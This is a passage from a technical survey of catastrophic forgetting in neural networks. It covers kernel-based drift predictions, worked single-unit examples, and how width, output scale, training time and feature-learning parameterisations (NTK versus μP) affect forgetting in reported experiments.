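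Task A has the input (1, 0) with target √2, and training on it ends at a = √2 and w = (1, 0). Task B has an input of length 1 at 60° to A's, with target 0. After task A the network outputs 0.707 at B's input, so the residual is −0.707. With one input per task, the predicted drift on A is this residual times K_AB/K_BB.

At initialisation the ratio K_AB/K_BB is 0.5, which gives a predicted drift of −0.354. After task A, K_AB is 1.5 and K_BB is 2.25, so the ratio is 0.667 and the predicted drift is −0.471. Training on B moves w to (0.75, −0.433), at right angles to B's input, and lowers a² to 1.75. The output on A therefore falls from 1.414 to 0.992, a true drift of −0.422.

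The initial kernel underestimates the drift by 16%, and the kernel measured after task A overestimates it by 12%. Learning A gives w a component that both inputs share, which adds the term (w·x)(w·x′) to the kernel and raises the ratio. Learning B then removes the part of w along B's input, and the ratio falls back to 0.5 by the end, so no single measurement of the kernel describes all of training on B.

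If a² starts at 10 instead of 1, the vector w grows only to length 0.44 to fit task A, and a² rises by just 2%. The ratio K_AB/K_BB moves from 0.500 to 0.507, and the true drift is −0.356.

Increasing the starting value of a is exactly equivalent here to increasing the width. A network that adds the outputs of m copies of the original unit and divides by √m has, for m = 100, the same drift as a single unit that starts at a² = 10.

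| Copies of the unit | Ratio K_AB/K_BB after A | Drift predicted by initial kernel | Drift predicted by kernel after A | True drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | −0.354 | −0.471 | −0.422 |
| 10 | 0.553 | −0.354 | −0.391 | −0.373 |
| 100 | 0.507 | −0.354 | −0.359 | −0.356 |

As the width m grows, the initial kernel's error falls from 0.068 to 0.020 and then to 0.0026, approaching the 1/m rate. The starting weights aren't random, so all of this error comes from the weights moving during training.

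### Output scale matters as much as width

Multiplying the single unit's output by 10 has the same effect as using 100 copies. Chizat and colleagues described this effect of output scale. When the output is multiplied by a large constant α, the parameters need to move only about 1/α as far to produce a given change in it, and the gradients barely change over that short distance.

If the initial output isn't near zero, the multiplication enlarges it too, and the parameters must move far to correct it. Chizat and colleagues also show a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose training becomes lazy when the initial weights have a large variance, much as it did for the single unit with a larger starting a.

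In the usual theory, widening a network makes it lazy because the output is scaled by 1/√m. Dividing the outputs of the m copies by m instead gives a ratio of 0.667 after task A at every width, so widening does not improve the linear prediction. This is why networks in some infinite-width limits still learn features.

The required width also depends on the size of the targets. In the example, the kernel's relative movement depends only on the squared target divided by m, so a target ten times as large needs 100 times the width to keep that movement the same. A width is therefore large enough for the linear prediction only for a particular parameterisation and label scale.

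### Do the gradients stay put in practice?

Wenger and colleagues tested a condition that a nearly linear network should satisfy. It comes from a proof that natural gradient descent, an optimiser that rescales its steps using curvature, converges quickly. Let J(θ) be the matrix of output gradients on the training inputs and λ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at initialisation. At every θ within a distance ρ of the starting point, the condition requires

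‖J(θ) − J(θ_0)‖ ≤ (C/3) √λ, with C ≤ ½ and ρ = 3‖r_0‖/√λ.

r_0 is the initial residual, and the norm on the left is the matrix's largest singular value. An exactly linear model has C = 0. Wenger and colleagues drew random parameter settings at distance ρ and, for each one, computed the smallest C that satisfies the inequality. A single C above ½ shows that the condition fails.

The simplest problem tested had 16 training examples with two-dimensional inputs and a noisy sine wave as the target. The network had one hidden ReLU layer, and only that layer's weights were trained. Theory guarantees that the condition holds for such a network at sufficient width, but it still failed at widths up to 10 million. Progress is slow because, in the theory, the change in the gradients shrinks only as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so cutting it by a factor of 10 takes a million times as many units.

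Fully connected networks with three and five layers did better once they had about 500 units per layer, but their computed values stayed well above ½. For wide ResNets with ten layers, trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the computed value was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data made it worse.

This is strong evidence against using that convergence theorem for practical networks, but weaker evidence against the drift formula. The distance ρ is at least three times as far as the linearised network would move to fit the data, and the test moves the parameters in random directions rather than along the path that training follows. In the ResNet experiment, the network was trained to output the class number, from 0 to 9, and such large targets push a network away from the lazy regime.

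Lee and colleagues compared the outputs of a wide ResNet with those of its linearised version along the actual training path and found close agreement. A network can therefore fail the gradient test and still follow its linearised version fairly well. Neither experiment measures the error in the predicted drift between two tasks. Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of tasks, and the weights of their wide ResNets moved far from initialisation at every width they tried.

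### Other ways out of the lazy regime

A network wide enough to stay in the lazy regime for two tasks may still leave it over a sequence of 50. Karakida and Akaho assume a finite number of tasks when they let the width go to infinity. If each task moves the parameters by a distance D, K tasks can move them by up to KD, or by √K · D if the movements are at right angles. The error of the linear approximation typically grows with the square of the total distance. A gradual departure from the lazy regime is consistent with the steady growth in kernel movement that Doan and colleagues measured on their MNIST sequences.

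A large learning rate can also take a network out of the lazy regime, even on one example. Suppose the output is f = a·w, with a = 2, w = 1, a target of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. The kernel is a² + w² = 5. The linearised network multiplies its output by 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 at every step, so its output goes from 2 to −3 to 4.5 and diverges. The real network's output goes from 2 to −1 to −0.25, while its kernel falls from 5 to 2 to 0.5. Training succeeds because the kernel changes, so the linear prediction, which holds the kernel fixed, fails.

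The theorem of Lee and colleagues excludes such cases by requiring a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix. For a kernel of 5, this bound is 0.2. In the standard parameterisation, without the 1/√m factors, the kernel grows in proportion to width, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/m. Widening an ordinary network at a fixed learning rate therefore eventually violates the theorem's condition.

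A third way for the linear prediction to fail is long training with cross-entropy. Under squared error, the outputs stop at their targets. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's output grows, so once the network classifies every example correctly, further training increases the outputs without limit. When the unit that starts at a = 1 and w = 0 trains on a single input of length 1, its kernel at output f is √(1 + 4f²). The kernel rises from 1 to 3 when the unit fits a target of √2. If the unit trains with cross-entropy until it gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 99.9%, f is about 6.9 and the kernel is about 14 times its starting value.

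With 100 copies of the unit, the same training raises the kernel by only about 70%. Greater width therefore delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues trained on the full MNIST dataset with cross-entropy and found that the gap between the real and linearised networks became much larger late in training if the two had already separated before this steady growth in their outputs began.

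### A guarantee for gradient descent on a sequence of tasks

*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) gives a single bound on forgetting that depends on width, data and training time. The network has one hidden layer of m units with activation t²/2, fixed output weights of +1 or −1, and the usual 1/√m factor. It trains on K tasks in order, with n examples and T steps of gradient descent per task.

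Every task is a version of the XOR problem in d dimensions. The inputs form four Gaussian clusters, centred at μ₊, −μ₊, μ₋ and −μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are perpendicular. The first two clusters have label +1 and the other two have label −1, so no linear classifier can separate the labels. Centres from different tasks are perpendicular to each other. The centres have length about 1/√d, and the noise in any one direction is smaller by a power of log d.

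The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). Until the output reaches 1 on the correct side, each example pulls on the parameters with constant strength, and Taheri and colleagues' analysis stays in this phase. The residual is then just the label y. At infinite width the kernel of this network is (x·x′)², so the drift that a later task causes at an input x from an earlier one is

Δ(x) ≈ ηT × the average of (x·x_b)² y_b over the later task's examples b.

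This is the kernel prediction again, but without the inverse of K_BB, because training stops before the residuals shrink.

The bound on the rise in task k's training loss after all K tasks has three terms, up to logarithmic factors:

ηT √(K − k) / (d√n) + ηT √(K − k) / (d² · polylog d) + (ηT)² K² / √m,

where polylog d stands for a power of log d. The n in the first term is the number of examples in each later task. That term comes from chance overlap between task k and a finite sample of later data, so more later examples reduce it. The middle term comes from noise in task k's own inputs, which gives them a small component along the later tasks' centres. Neither more data nor more width removes it. The last term is the departure from the linear description, and only that one shrinks with width.

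Taheri and colleagues prove that forgetting vanishes as d grows if ηT is of order d², n is of order d²K and m is at least of order d⁸K⁴, with the conditions on n and m holding up to logarithmic factors. The number of tasks may grow no faster than a power of log d. The increase in test loss also vanishes under these conditions. The bound on forgetting falls very slowly, as a power of 1/log d.

With d = 10 and two tasks, the width condition d⁸K⁴ requires 1.6 billion units, ignoring constants. This is probably far more than necessary, because Taheri and colleagues show that a single task of this kind needs only about d⁴ units. Their experiments show the predicted trends at widths of 10,000 or less.

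Longer training on each task improves learning but worsens forgetting. Taheri and colleagues doubled the steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 in a sequence of six XOR tasks. Task 1's loss was lower at the end of its own training, but it then rose more during the later tasks and finished higher than with 2,000 steps.

More examples in the later tasks reduced forgetting of the first, both on XOR data and on pairs of MNIST digits. Karakida and Akaho's theory gives the opposite result for a large second task whose target differs from the first task's. These results are compatible because extra data averages away accidental interference when the tasks are perpendicular, but makes the network fit the conflicting outputs more closely when the tasks require different outputs for the same inputs.

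Taheri and colleagues also prove that penalizing movement away from the previous task's parameters doesn't improve these scalings. In their setting, adding the penalty is equivalent to training without it at a smaller learning rate. This equivalence depends on the constant slope of the hinge loss. Under squared error, the penalty shrinks what the network learns by a different fraction along each eigenvector of K_BB, and no single learning rate reproduces that.

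## Do wider networks forget less in experiments?

In kernel theory, the effect of width on forgetting depends on whether the tasks share a head. If they do, the drift on task A approaches the infinite-width kernel's value as the network gets wider. That value is usually not zero, and the drift could approach it from above or below, so forgetting need not shrink. With separate heads the limiting drift is zero, so forgetting should eventually disappear. Experiments published between 2020 and 2024 tested widths from 32 to 65,536 units and gave conflicting results on whether width reduces forgetting.

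### The first results, 2020–2022

An appendix to *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports an early test with three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). Each network learned two sets of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence, with a separate output head for each set. It trained on each task for 30 epochs (passes through the data), long enough to classify every training image correctly. Wider networks were more accurate on each task, but they lost about as much accuracy on the first task as narrower ones did.

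Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) came to the opposite conclusion in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*. They trained networks with two hidden layers on five Rotated MNIST tasks, and ten-layer WideResNets on 20 Split CIFAR-100 tasks of five classes each. They trained every network for five epochs per task and tuned hyperparameters separately for each width. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. Giving the WideResNet eight times as many channels cut it from 37.3 to 29.4. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so their lower forgetting did not come from learning new tasks less well.

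Extra depth did not reduce forgetting. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units forgot 31.4 points, while one with eight layers of 128 units, which has nearly as many parameters, forgot 35.4. Among WideResNets with about 3.6 million parameters, the one with ten layers forgot 29.4 points and the one with 28 layers forgot 36.2. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that deep networks have larger gradients in their early layers, which push the parameters further from the old solution. During the fifth Rotated MNIST task, the first-layer gradient was almost three times as large with eight layers as with two.

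They argue that capacity can't be the whole explanation. A linear model and a two-layer network without nonlinearities can represent exactly the same functions, but they prove that on some pairs of tasks only the two-layer network forgets. The single unit f(x) = a(w·x), starting at a = 1 and w = 0, shows how. After it fits task A, a target of √2 at the input (1, 0), it has a = √2 and w = (1, 0). Task B has a target of √2 at the perpendicular input (0, 1). A linear model could fit B without changing its output on A. The unit fits B by increasing both a and the second entry of w, and the larger a raises its output on A from 1.414 to 1.653. The kernel between the two inputs is zero when training on B begins, so the linearized model predicts no drift. With m = 100 copies of the unit and the usual 1/√m factor, the drift is only 0.013.

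Width should therefore remove the forgetting that comes from changes in shared weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this in their trained networks, and found that in wider ones:

- the loss gradients of different tasks, each measured at the end of its own task, were closer to perpendicular;
- individual entries of the gradient were smaller, which they describe as sparsity;
- the parameters stayed closer to the first task's solution, relative to their size.

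Nearly perpendicular gradients, smaller gradient entries and small relative parameter movement are all consistent with lazy training, but they aren't strong evidence that lazy training reduced the forgetting. Kernel theory predicts perpendicular gradients for separate heads. With a shared head, the angle between the output gradients at two inputs settles at a value determined by the limiting kernel, which is usually not 90°. Smaller entries are expected when a gradient of similar length has more entries, and they don't mean that most parameters stop changing. Small relative movement doesn't imply small output drift, because many small parameter changes in a wide network can add up to a large change in its output.

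Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, studied model size more generally. They pretrained image classifiers on 14 million ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned them on two halves of CIFAR-10, task A followed by task B, with separate heads. For each model they varied the learning rate and number of steps on B and plotted the best achievable accuracy on A at each accuracy on B. This trade-off improved steadily with size. The smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5 points on A, and the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a point.

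ResNets trained from scratch showed no clear benefit from size. To check whether pretraining did more than raise accuracy on task A, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ResNets early, when their accuracy matched that of the networks trained from scratch. The pretrained ResNets still forgot less than the networks trained from scratch.

The ResNets, which ranged from 14 to 63 million parameters, differed in depth but not in width. The result that extra depth doesn't help networks trained from scratch agrees with the earlier finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues, although people often cite it as a conflict. The vision transformers differed in both depth and width, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

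Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much the hidden representations of different classes overlapped after task A. In a 101-layer ResNet, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 when trained from scratch and 0.466 when pretrained. They suggest that low overlap partly explains the pretrained network's resistance to forgetting. But 0.466 is an intermediate value, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* had found that forgetting was worst at intermediate overlap, so overlap is at best a partial explanation.

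### Training time

Wenger and colleagues repeated the width experiments in 2023 and varied the training time. Their two-layer networks, trained on nine Rotated MNIST tasks, behaved as Mirzadeh and colleagues had found. Forgetting fell steadily with width, and the relative change in the weights approached zero.

The WideResNets behaved differently. Wenger and colleagues trained them on Split CIFAR-10, Split CIFAR-100 and Split-TinyImageNet. Wider networks forgot less with five epochs of training per task, but not with 50, where the weights moved far from their starting values at every width.

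Wenger and colleagues attribute the apparent benefit of width at five epochs mainly to poor learning. The drop in accuracy understates forgetting in a network that never learned the task well, and it can rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose a task has five classes, so guessing gives 20%. One network reaches 50% and later falls to 35%, while another reaches 85% and falls to 60%. The first looks better because it lost 15 points and the second lost 25. But the first lost half of its advantage over guessing, while the second lost only 38%. In the experiments, short training reduced peak accuracy more in the wider networks, so measured forgetting fell with width even though the wider networks did not retain more.

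However, this can't explain the original result. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments on Split CIFAR-100, accuracy immediately after learning each task rose with width, from 81.1% to 87.5%. Forgetting as a share of that accuracy fell from 46% to 34%, so the raw drop in forgetting understates the improvement. The two groups used the same kind of network and the same number of epochs. One likely reason for the difference is that Wenger and colleagues kept a learning rate of 0.1 at every width, while Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned theirs.

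The results at 50 epochs matter more, because low accuracy is no longer a problem, and they fit the older experiments. The networks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* trained for 30 epochs and showed almost no effect of width. Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets from scratch for 15,000 steps per task, or roughly 300 epochs. Width reduced forgetting in convolutional networks when training was short and did little when it was long. These experiments all used separate heads, for which the infinite-width limit predicts no forgetting, so fully trained networks of ordinary width are far from that limit.

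### Widths up to 65,536

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, tried to determine how quickly forgetting falls with width. They bound the expected size of the drift on task t after training on later tasks up to t′. For a network with L layers and all its units in use, the bound is proportional to

(t′ − t) · L · 2^L · (product of the layers' norms) · γ m^(−β),

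where a layer's norm is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and γ and β are positive numbers that depend on the data.

The factor m^(−β) comes from Guha and Lakshman's assumption that training on one task moves each layer's weights by at most γ m^(−β) relative to the layer's norm. They base this on the common observation that the weights of wide networks move less, and say that they have not proved it. The rest then follows from a standard argument. If every layer changes only a little, the output can change only by a limited amount, and the changes from successive tasks at worst add up.

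They estimated β from how far the weights moved in networks of different widths, and got 0.311 on Rotated MNIST and 0.12 on Rotated Fashion MNIST, a harder version with pictures of clothing. Halving m^(−β) requires multiplying the width m by 2^(1/β), which is about 9 on the first benchmark and about 320 on the second.

Even these rates are too optimistic, because the product of norms also depends on width. Under common initialisations, the typical size of an input weight doesn't depend on m, so the norm of the input layer grows as √m once the network is much wider than its input. If the other norms stay constant, the full bound scales as m^(½ − β), which increases with width for both fitted values of β. In the lazy regime β is ½, so the bound stays constant, as it must if the drift has a non-zero limit. Guha and Lakshman note that the norms may depend on width, and they give a second bound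 that replaces the norms with measures of how stable each layer is to noise. They don't measure those quantities in their own networks, so neither bound shows that drift falls as m^(−β).

Their measurements are more informative than the bound. They trained ReLU networks for five epochs on each of the five rotation angles that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. The table gives average forgetting in percentage points.

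| Width | Mirzadeh and colleagues, Rotated MNIST | Guha and Lakshman, Rotated MNIST | Guha and Lakshman, Rotated Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| 128 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 46.0 |
| 512 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 45.6 |
| 2,048 | 26.7 | 31.2 | 44.8 |
| 8,192 | – | 28.9 | 44.5 |
| 32,768 | – | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | – | 26.7 | 44.6 |

From the narrowest network to the widest, m^(−β) falls by a factor of almost 11 on Rotated MNIST and by a factor of 2.5 on Rotated Fashion MNIST. Measured forgetting fell by a factor of 1.4 on Rotated MNIST and barely changed on Rotated Fashion MNIST. The bound is on drift and the table shows lost accuracy, so the two need not match, but the bound clearly doesn't predict the measured forgetting.

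In Guha and Lakshman's Rotated MNIST experiments, each doubling of the width reduced forgetting by about 1.1 points on average up to a width of 2,048, and by about the same amount from there to 32,768. Only the last doubling brought no improvement. These figures don't really support their conclusion that forgetting changes much less beyond a width of about 2,048. Returns per added unit do diminish, since each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. A plateau near 27 points would be consistent with a non-zero kernel limit, but one doubling is too little evidence for a plateau.

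The two groups also got different results on the same benchmark: going from 32 to 2,048 units reduced forgetting by 10.2 points in one study and by 6.5 in the other. Mirzadeh and colleagues used two hidden layers and tuned each width, whereas Guha and Lakshman used one hidden layer and fixed the other hyperparameters. Either difference could affect forgetting as much as a large increase in width.

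Wider networks don't always forget less, even with short training. On rotated images of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), width had little effect on forgetting in networks with one hidden layer and increased it in networks with two or three. WideResNets with 20 times the usual number of channels forgot 40.1 points on the same images, compared with 43.8 at the usual width, but forgetting rose and fell at the widths in between.

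Keeping tasks on mostly separate units reduced forgetting far more than adding units did. Guha and Lakshman let each task use a random 10% of the units in a network of width 16,384, so any two tasks shared only about 1% of the units. Forgetting on Rotated MNIST dropped from 27.9 points to 0.2. The method requires knowing which task an input belongs to, so that the right units can be switched on.

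### Experiments since 2025

The experiments up to 2024 used networks that are small by current standards, and nearly all the experiments used images. More recent work is mostly on language models, whose developers usually increase width, depth and training data together, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of width.

The results for fine-tuning are mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, but that size helped only marginally when the extra training was on text from a specialised domain. *RL's Razor* (2025) made a stricter comparison. It fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions and compared their accuracy on older benchmarks at each level of accuracy on the new task. The larger models started out better on both the old and new tasks, but like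 the smaller ones, they reached high accuracy on the new task only by losing accuracy on the older benchmarks.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, controlled for more of the differences between models by pretraining transformers of several sizes to the same loss and then fine-tuning them to the same loss on new text. This kept a model from appearing to forget less merely because it had learned less. Larger models forgot less. Among models of one size, those pretrained for longer forgot more. A model with 6 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. When trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, or 120 million tokens, the same model could learn Spanish without getting worse at English.

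Marek and colleagues explain this by spare capacity, arguing that a model that has already filled its parameters must overwrite something to learn anything new. On this account, forgetting depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data already learned. Linear theory has a similar condition, since two tasks can use separate directions only if there are enough parameters for both. But penalising changes in the model's predictions on its old data reduced forgetting much more than greater size did, and lower learning rates during fine-tuning also helped, up to a point.

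In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting within a single training run. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, scaled mainly in width, and inserted 100 examples of an artificial task every 100 steps. Larger models kept more of the task between insertions. In the model with 20 million parameters, the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that improved the artificial task averaged 0.10 and varied widely from step to step. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average was close to zero.

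In their simplified model, a linear network learns its features from a mixture of tasks, so their explanation does not involve lazy training. A wide network has room to fit the common tasks almost completely, so the gradients from those tasks become weak and stop overwriting what it has learned about rare ones. In terms of the drift formula, width shrinks the residual r_B without necessarily changing the kernel. This could also apply to separate tasks, but only if the network had already learned most of task B before training on it, as a pretrained model often has.

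*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of robot controllers, found the clearest benefit from size in models trained from scratch. The smallest model had a forgetting score of 0.11 and the largest had −0.05, where a negative score means that later training improved earlier tasks. The comparison was preliminary, and the smallest model also differed from the others in its type of vision network.

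Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured the opposite kind of interference, in which early training impairs later learning. They trained networks on images with random labels and then mainly on a real classification task. Narrow networks ended up worse at the real task than networks of the same width that had started with it, but this gap almost vanished in wide networks. The units most active in the two phases also generally overlapped less as width grew. However, networks of every size did poorly on the random labels from the first phase, so greater width did not preserve the old task.

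Size also brought no clear benefit when larger models were trained on more data. Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more data. Training first on code, mathematics or another language made the final loss on English worse at all three sizes. As in Marek and colleagues' experiments, size relative to the data seems to be a better guide than size alone.

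### What the experiments leave unexplained

Nobody has shown which part of the drift formula changes with width. A wider network could forget less because its cross-task kernel is smaller, because it starts task B with a smaller residual, or because its kernel moves less during training. The studies by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Wenger and colleagues, and Guha and Lakshman measured accuracy and the movement of the weights, but did not compare the drift at each width with the kernel's prediction. Forgetting could therefore fall with width in an experiment, as the theory allows, for reasons unrelated to it.

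It is also unclear why longer training removes the benefit of width in WideResNets. Their weights move a lot, which suggests that they learn new features at every width. Graldi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much feature learning a network's parameterisation and training time allow. That would account for the convolutional networks, but it doesn't obviously explain why, with the same five epochs of training, width increased forgetting on rotated house numbers and reduced it on rotated digits.

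## How does feature learning change forgetting?

Widening a network under the usual scaling also makes its training lazier, so the experiments on width changed both at once. Graldi and colleagues separated width from feature learning by varying each while holding the other fixed. They concluded that feature learning drives forgetting, and that widening a network reduces forgetting only when it also reduces feature learning.

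### Two parameterisations and a dial

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units. The input to unit i is h_i(x), its output weight is v_i, and all weights start as standard normal random numbers. The network's output is

f(x) = (1/(γ√m)) Σ v_i φ(h_i(x)),

where φ is the nonlinearity and γ is an extra output scale. Dividing the output by γ also divides its gradients by γ, so the outputs would learn γ² times more slowly. Multiplying the learning rate by γ² makes up for this. The hidden units now have gradients γ times smaller and a learning rate γ² times larger, so they move γ times as far while the outputs learn at the same speed.

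The NTK parameterisation sets γ to 1. The maximal-update parameterisation (μP) sets γ to γ₀√m, where γ₀ doesn't depend on width.

| | NTK parameterisation | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor of the sum over hidden units | √m | γ₀ m |
| Learning rate | η | η γ₀² m |
| Typical change in a hidden unit's input during training | 1/√m | γ₀ |

Greater width makes a network lazier only in the setting in the first column. Under μP, the hidden units move by about the same amount at any width, and γ₀ controls where training falls between lazy (γ₀ near 0) and full feature learning (γ₀ = 1).

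The NTK parameterisation and μP coincide when γ₀ = 1/√m, so widening a network under the NTK parameterisation is the same as widening it under μP while lowering γ₀. Graldi and colleagues matched the two at a base width of 64, which changes the conversion to γ₀ = √(64/m). Going from 64 to 4,096 channels under the NTK parameterisation therefore lowers γ₀ from 1 to 0.125.

### The rate of forgetting when the kernel moves

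Let r_A(t) and r_B(t) be the residuals on the two tasks at time t during training on B. Graldi and colleagues define forgetting F as half the rise in A's summed squared error since the end of training on A. Its rate of change is

dF/dt = − r_A(t) · K_AB(t) r_B(t).

Training on B changes A's outputs at the rate K_AB r_B and A's residual r_A at minus that rate, and the chain rule then gives the rate of forgetting. Forgetting falls when K_AB r_B points the same way as r_A, because training on B is then moving A's outputs towards their targets. If the network fitted A exactly, r_A is zero when training on B begins, so the rate of forgetting is also zero. It becomes positive once A's outputs have drifted.

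The equation holds at any width and any value of γ₀. If K_AB is constant, integrating the equation gives the same rise in loss as the drift formula. If the features change, K_AB(t) depends on everything the network has learned up to time t, so predicting forgetting requires tracking the kernel throughout training.

For one hidden layer and a shared head, the kernel has two parts:

K(a, b) = Φ(a, b) + G(a, b) · (a·b)/D,

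where D is the input dimension. Φ is the average over hidden units of φ(h_i(a)) φ(h_i(b)), and comes from training the output weights. G is the average of v_i² φ′(h_i(a)) φ′(h_i(b)), and comes from training the hidden weights. Learning a task changes both averages.

With separate heads, only the second part remains, and the product of the two heads' weights on each unit replaces v_i². That product averages to zero when B's head is new and random, so a lazy network of infinite width doesn't forget. But B's head grows towards the units active on B's inputs. If training on A has already aligned those units' activity with A's head, the products no longer average to zero. Both steps require feature learning, and each contributes a factor of γ₀, so the cross-task kernel grows roughly as γ₀², and with enough feature learning even an infinitely wide network with separate heads forgets.

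### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

To calculate K_AB(t) at infinite width, Graldi and colleagues extended dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, to a sequence of tasks. In a finite network, hidden units affect each other's movement only through the network's outputs, which are averages over the units. As the width goes to infinity, these averages stop being random, so each unit moves independently of the others, as a random draw from one distribution that changes over time. The averages and the units' movement determine each other, so their equations have to be solved together.

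A unit starts with random inputs h(x, 0) for all the examples of both tasks, whose covariances are the inner products between the examples divided by D. It also has a random output weight v(0). From then on,

h(x, t) = h(x, 0) + γ₀ ∫ Σ_b r_b(s) g_b(s) (x·b)/D ds

v(t) = v(0) + γ₀ ∫ Σ_b r_b(s) φ(h(b, s)) ds,

with g_b = v φ′(h(b)). Both integrals run from time 0 to t, and each sum covers the examples of whichever task is training at time s. Setting γ₀ to zero removes the integrals, which leaves the hidden units frozen and recovers the lazy regime. Graldi and colleagues solved the equations numerically by following 3,000 sampled units in small time steps.

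Training on task B starts from the distribution of units that training on task A produced. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses similar equations for pretraining followed by a second task, and also finds that learning on the second task depends on the history of the first.

The simulation is very small because its running time grows as the cube of both the number of examples and the number of tasks. Graldi and colleagues used 30 MNIST images, three per digit, and two tasks, the second of which shuffled every pixel. They measured only the training loss. To check the theory, they trained a real network with 4,096 hidden units on four such tasks at γ₀ = 1. The theory closely matched the network's cross-task kernels and its loss on every task throughout training. This is good evidence that the equations are right, but it doesn't test whether forgetting on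 30 memorised images resembles forgetting on test data.

The equations don't imply that feature learning always makes forgetting worse. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Graldi and colleagues expanded forgetting in powers of γ₀. The first term is the lazy network's forgetting, and the term in γ₀ is zero. The term in γ₀² combines the changes in the kernel and in both tasks' residuals, and it can be positive or negative depending on the tasks. The lack of a first-order term fits the finding that a wide network's kernel moves by about 1/m, since γ₀² is 1/m under the NTK parameterisation. Taheri and colleagues, whose bound covers only lazy training, call Graldi and colleagues' results preliminary and consider the feature-learning case open.

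### What happens as the dial turns

Most of the experiments by Graldi and colleagues used a ResNet with six residual layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent without momentum. The main benchmark was Split-CIFAR10, with five tasks of two classes each, separate heads and five epochs per task. They measured forgetting with a relative forgetting rate. For each task i except the last, let best_i be the highest accuracy the network reached on it before the final task, and final_i its accuracy at the end. With T tasks, the rate is

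(1/(T − 1)) Σ (best_i − final_i) / best_i.

This rate doesn't correct for chance accuracy. On a two-class task, a network that falls from 90% to 50% and one that falls from 60% to 50% have both lost everything they learned, but their rates are 44% and 17%. The laziest networks learned each task least well, so the rate probably understates their forgetting.

Forgetting fell as the network widened under the NTK parameterisation, but not under μP with γ₀ = 1, where the wider networks had nearly identical forgetting. The same happened with fully connected networks on Permuted MNIST.

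Graldi and colleagues use this to explain why Wenger and colleagues found that longer training removed the benefit of width. When they trained networks for longer under the NTK parameterisation, the features moved more, forgetting rose, and width helped less. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the default parameterisation in the PyTorch software library is equivalent to the NTK one. Wenger and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width, which breaks that equivalence and may have pushed their wide networks out of the lazy regime.

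Next they varied γ₀ at a fixed width of 4,096 and recorded how much the hidden representations of an earlier task's images changed while the network trained on later tasks. The change was small and nearly flat at low γ₀, then rose steeply above a threshold of roughly 0.1, and forgetting followed the same pattern. Wider networks forgot less below the threshold, but above it width didn't help, and in the fully connected networks it made forgetting slightly worse.

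Across all widths and values of γ₀, networks whose features changed more also forgot more (p < 10⁻³⁰). Part of this correlation comes from the benchmark's design, because with separate heads task A's outputs can change only if its features do. The sudden onset of forgetting as γ₀ rises is more informative.

The sudden rise has at least two possible explanations other than a true change of regime. Graldi and colleagues suggest that their learning rate, which grows as γ₀², may be too high for feature-learning networks and may cause the steep rise. The expansion in γ₀ suggests the other explanation, because a quantity that grows as γ₀² is 100 times smaller at γ₀ = 0.1 than at γ₀ = 1, so it would look flat at first and then steep without any threshold.

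Less forgetting didn't always mean better performance. More feature learning always lowered the test error when a network trained on all ten classes together, but when it trained on the tasks in sequence, the final error averaged over all tasks was lowest near γ₀ = 0.1 at every width tested. As γ₀ rose from a very low value, learning of each new task improved quickly and forgetting barely changed. Beyond 0.1, learning improved little while forgetting rose sharply. The fully connected networks and the infinite-width simulation also had their lowest average loss near 0.1.

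Since the best γ₀ didn't depend on width, it could be tuned on a small network and reused on a large one. Under the NTK parameterisation, width sets γ₀. By the conversion above, this ResNet would need 6,400 channels to reach γ₀ = 0.1, and widening it further would push γ₀ below 0.1.

Adding layers also increases feature learning under both parameterisations, which may explain why Mirzadeh and colleagues found that deeper networks forgot more. Graldi and colleagues tested a version of μP that also divides each residual layer's contribution by the square root of the depth. With this scaling, forgetting stayed the same as layers were added, and the best γ₀ was 0.1 at every depth. Without it, very deep networks eventually failed to learn even the current task, so part of the harm from depth was a failure of training.

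### Similar tasks allow more feature learning

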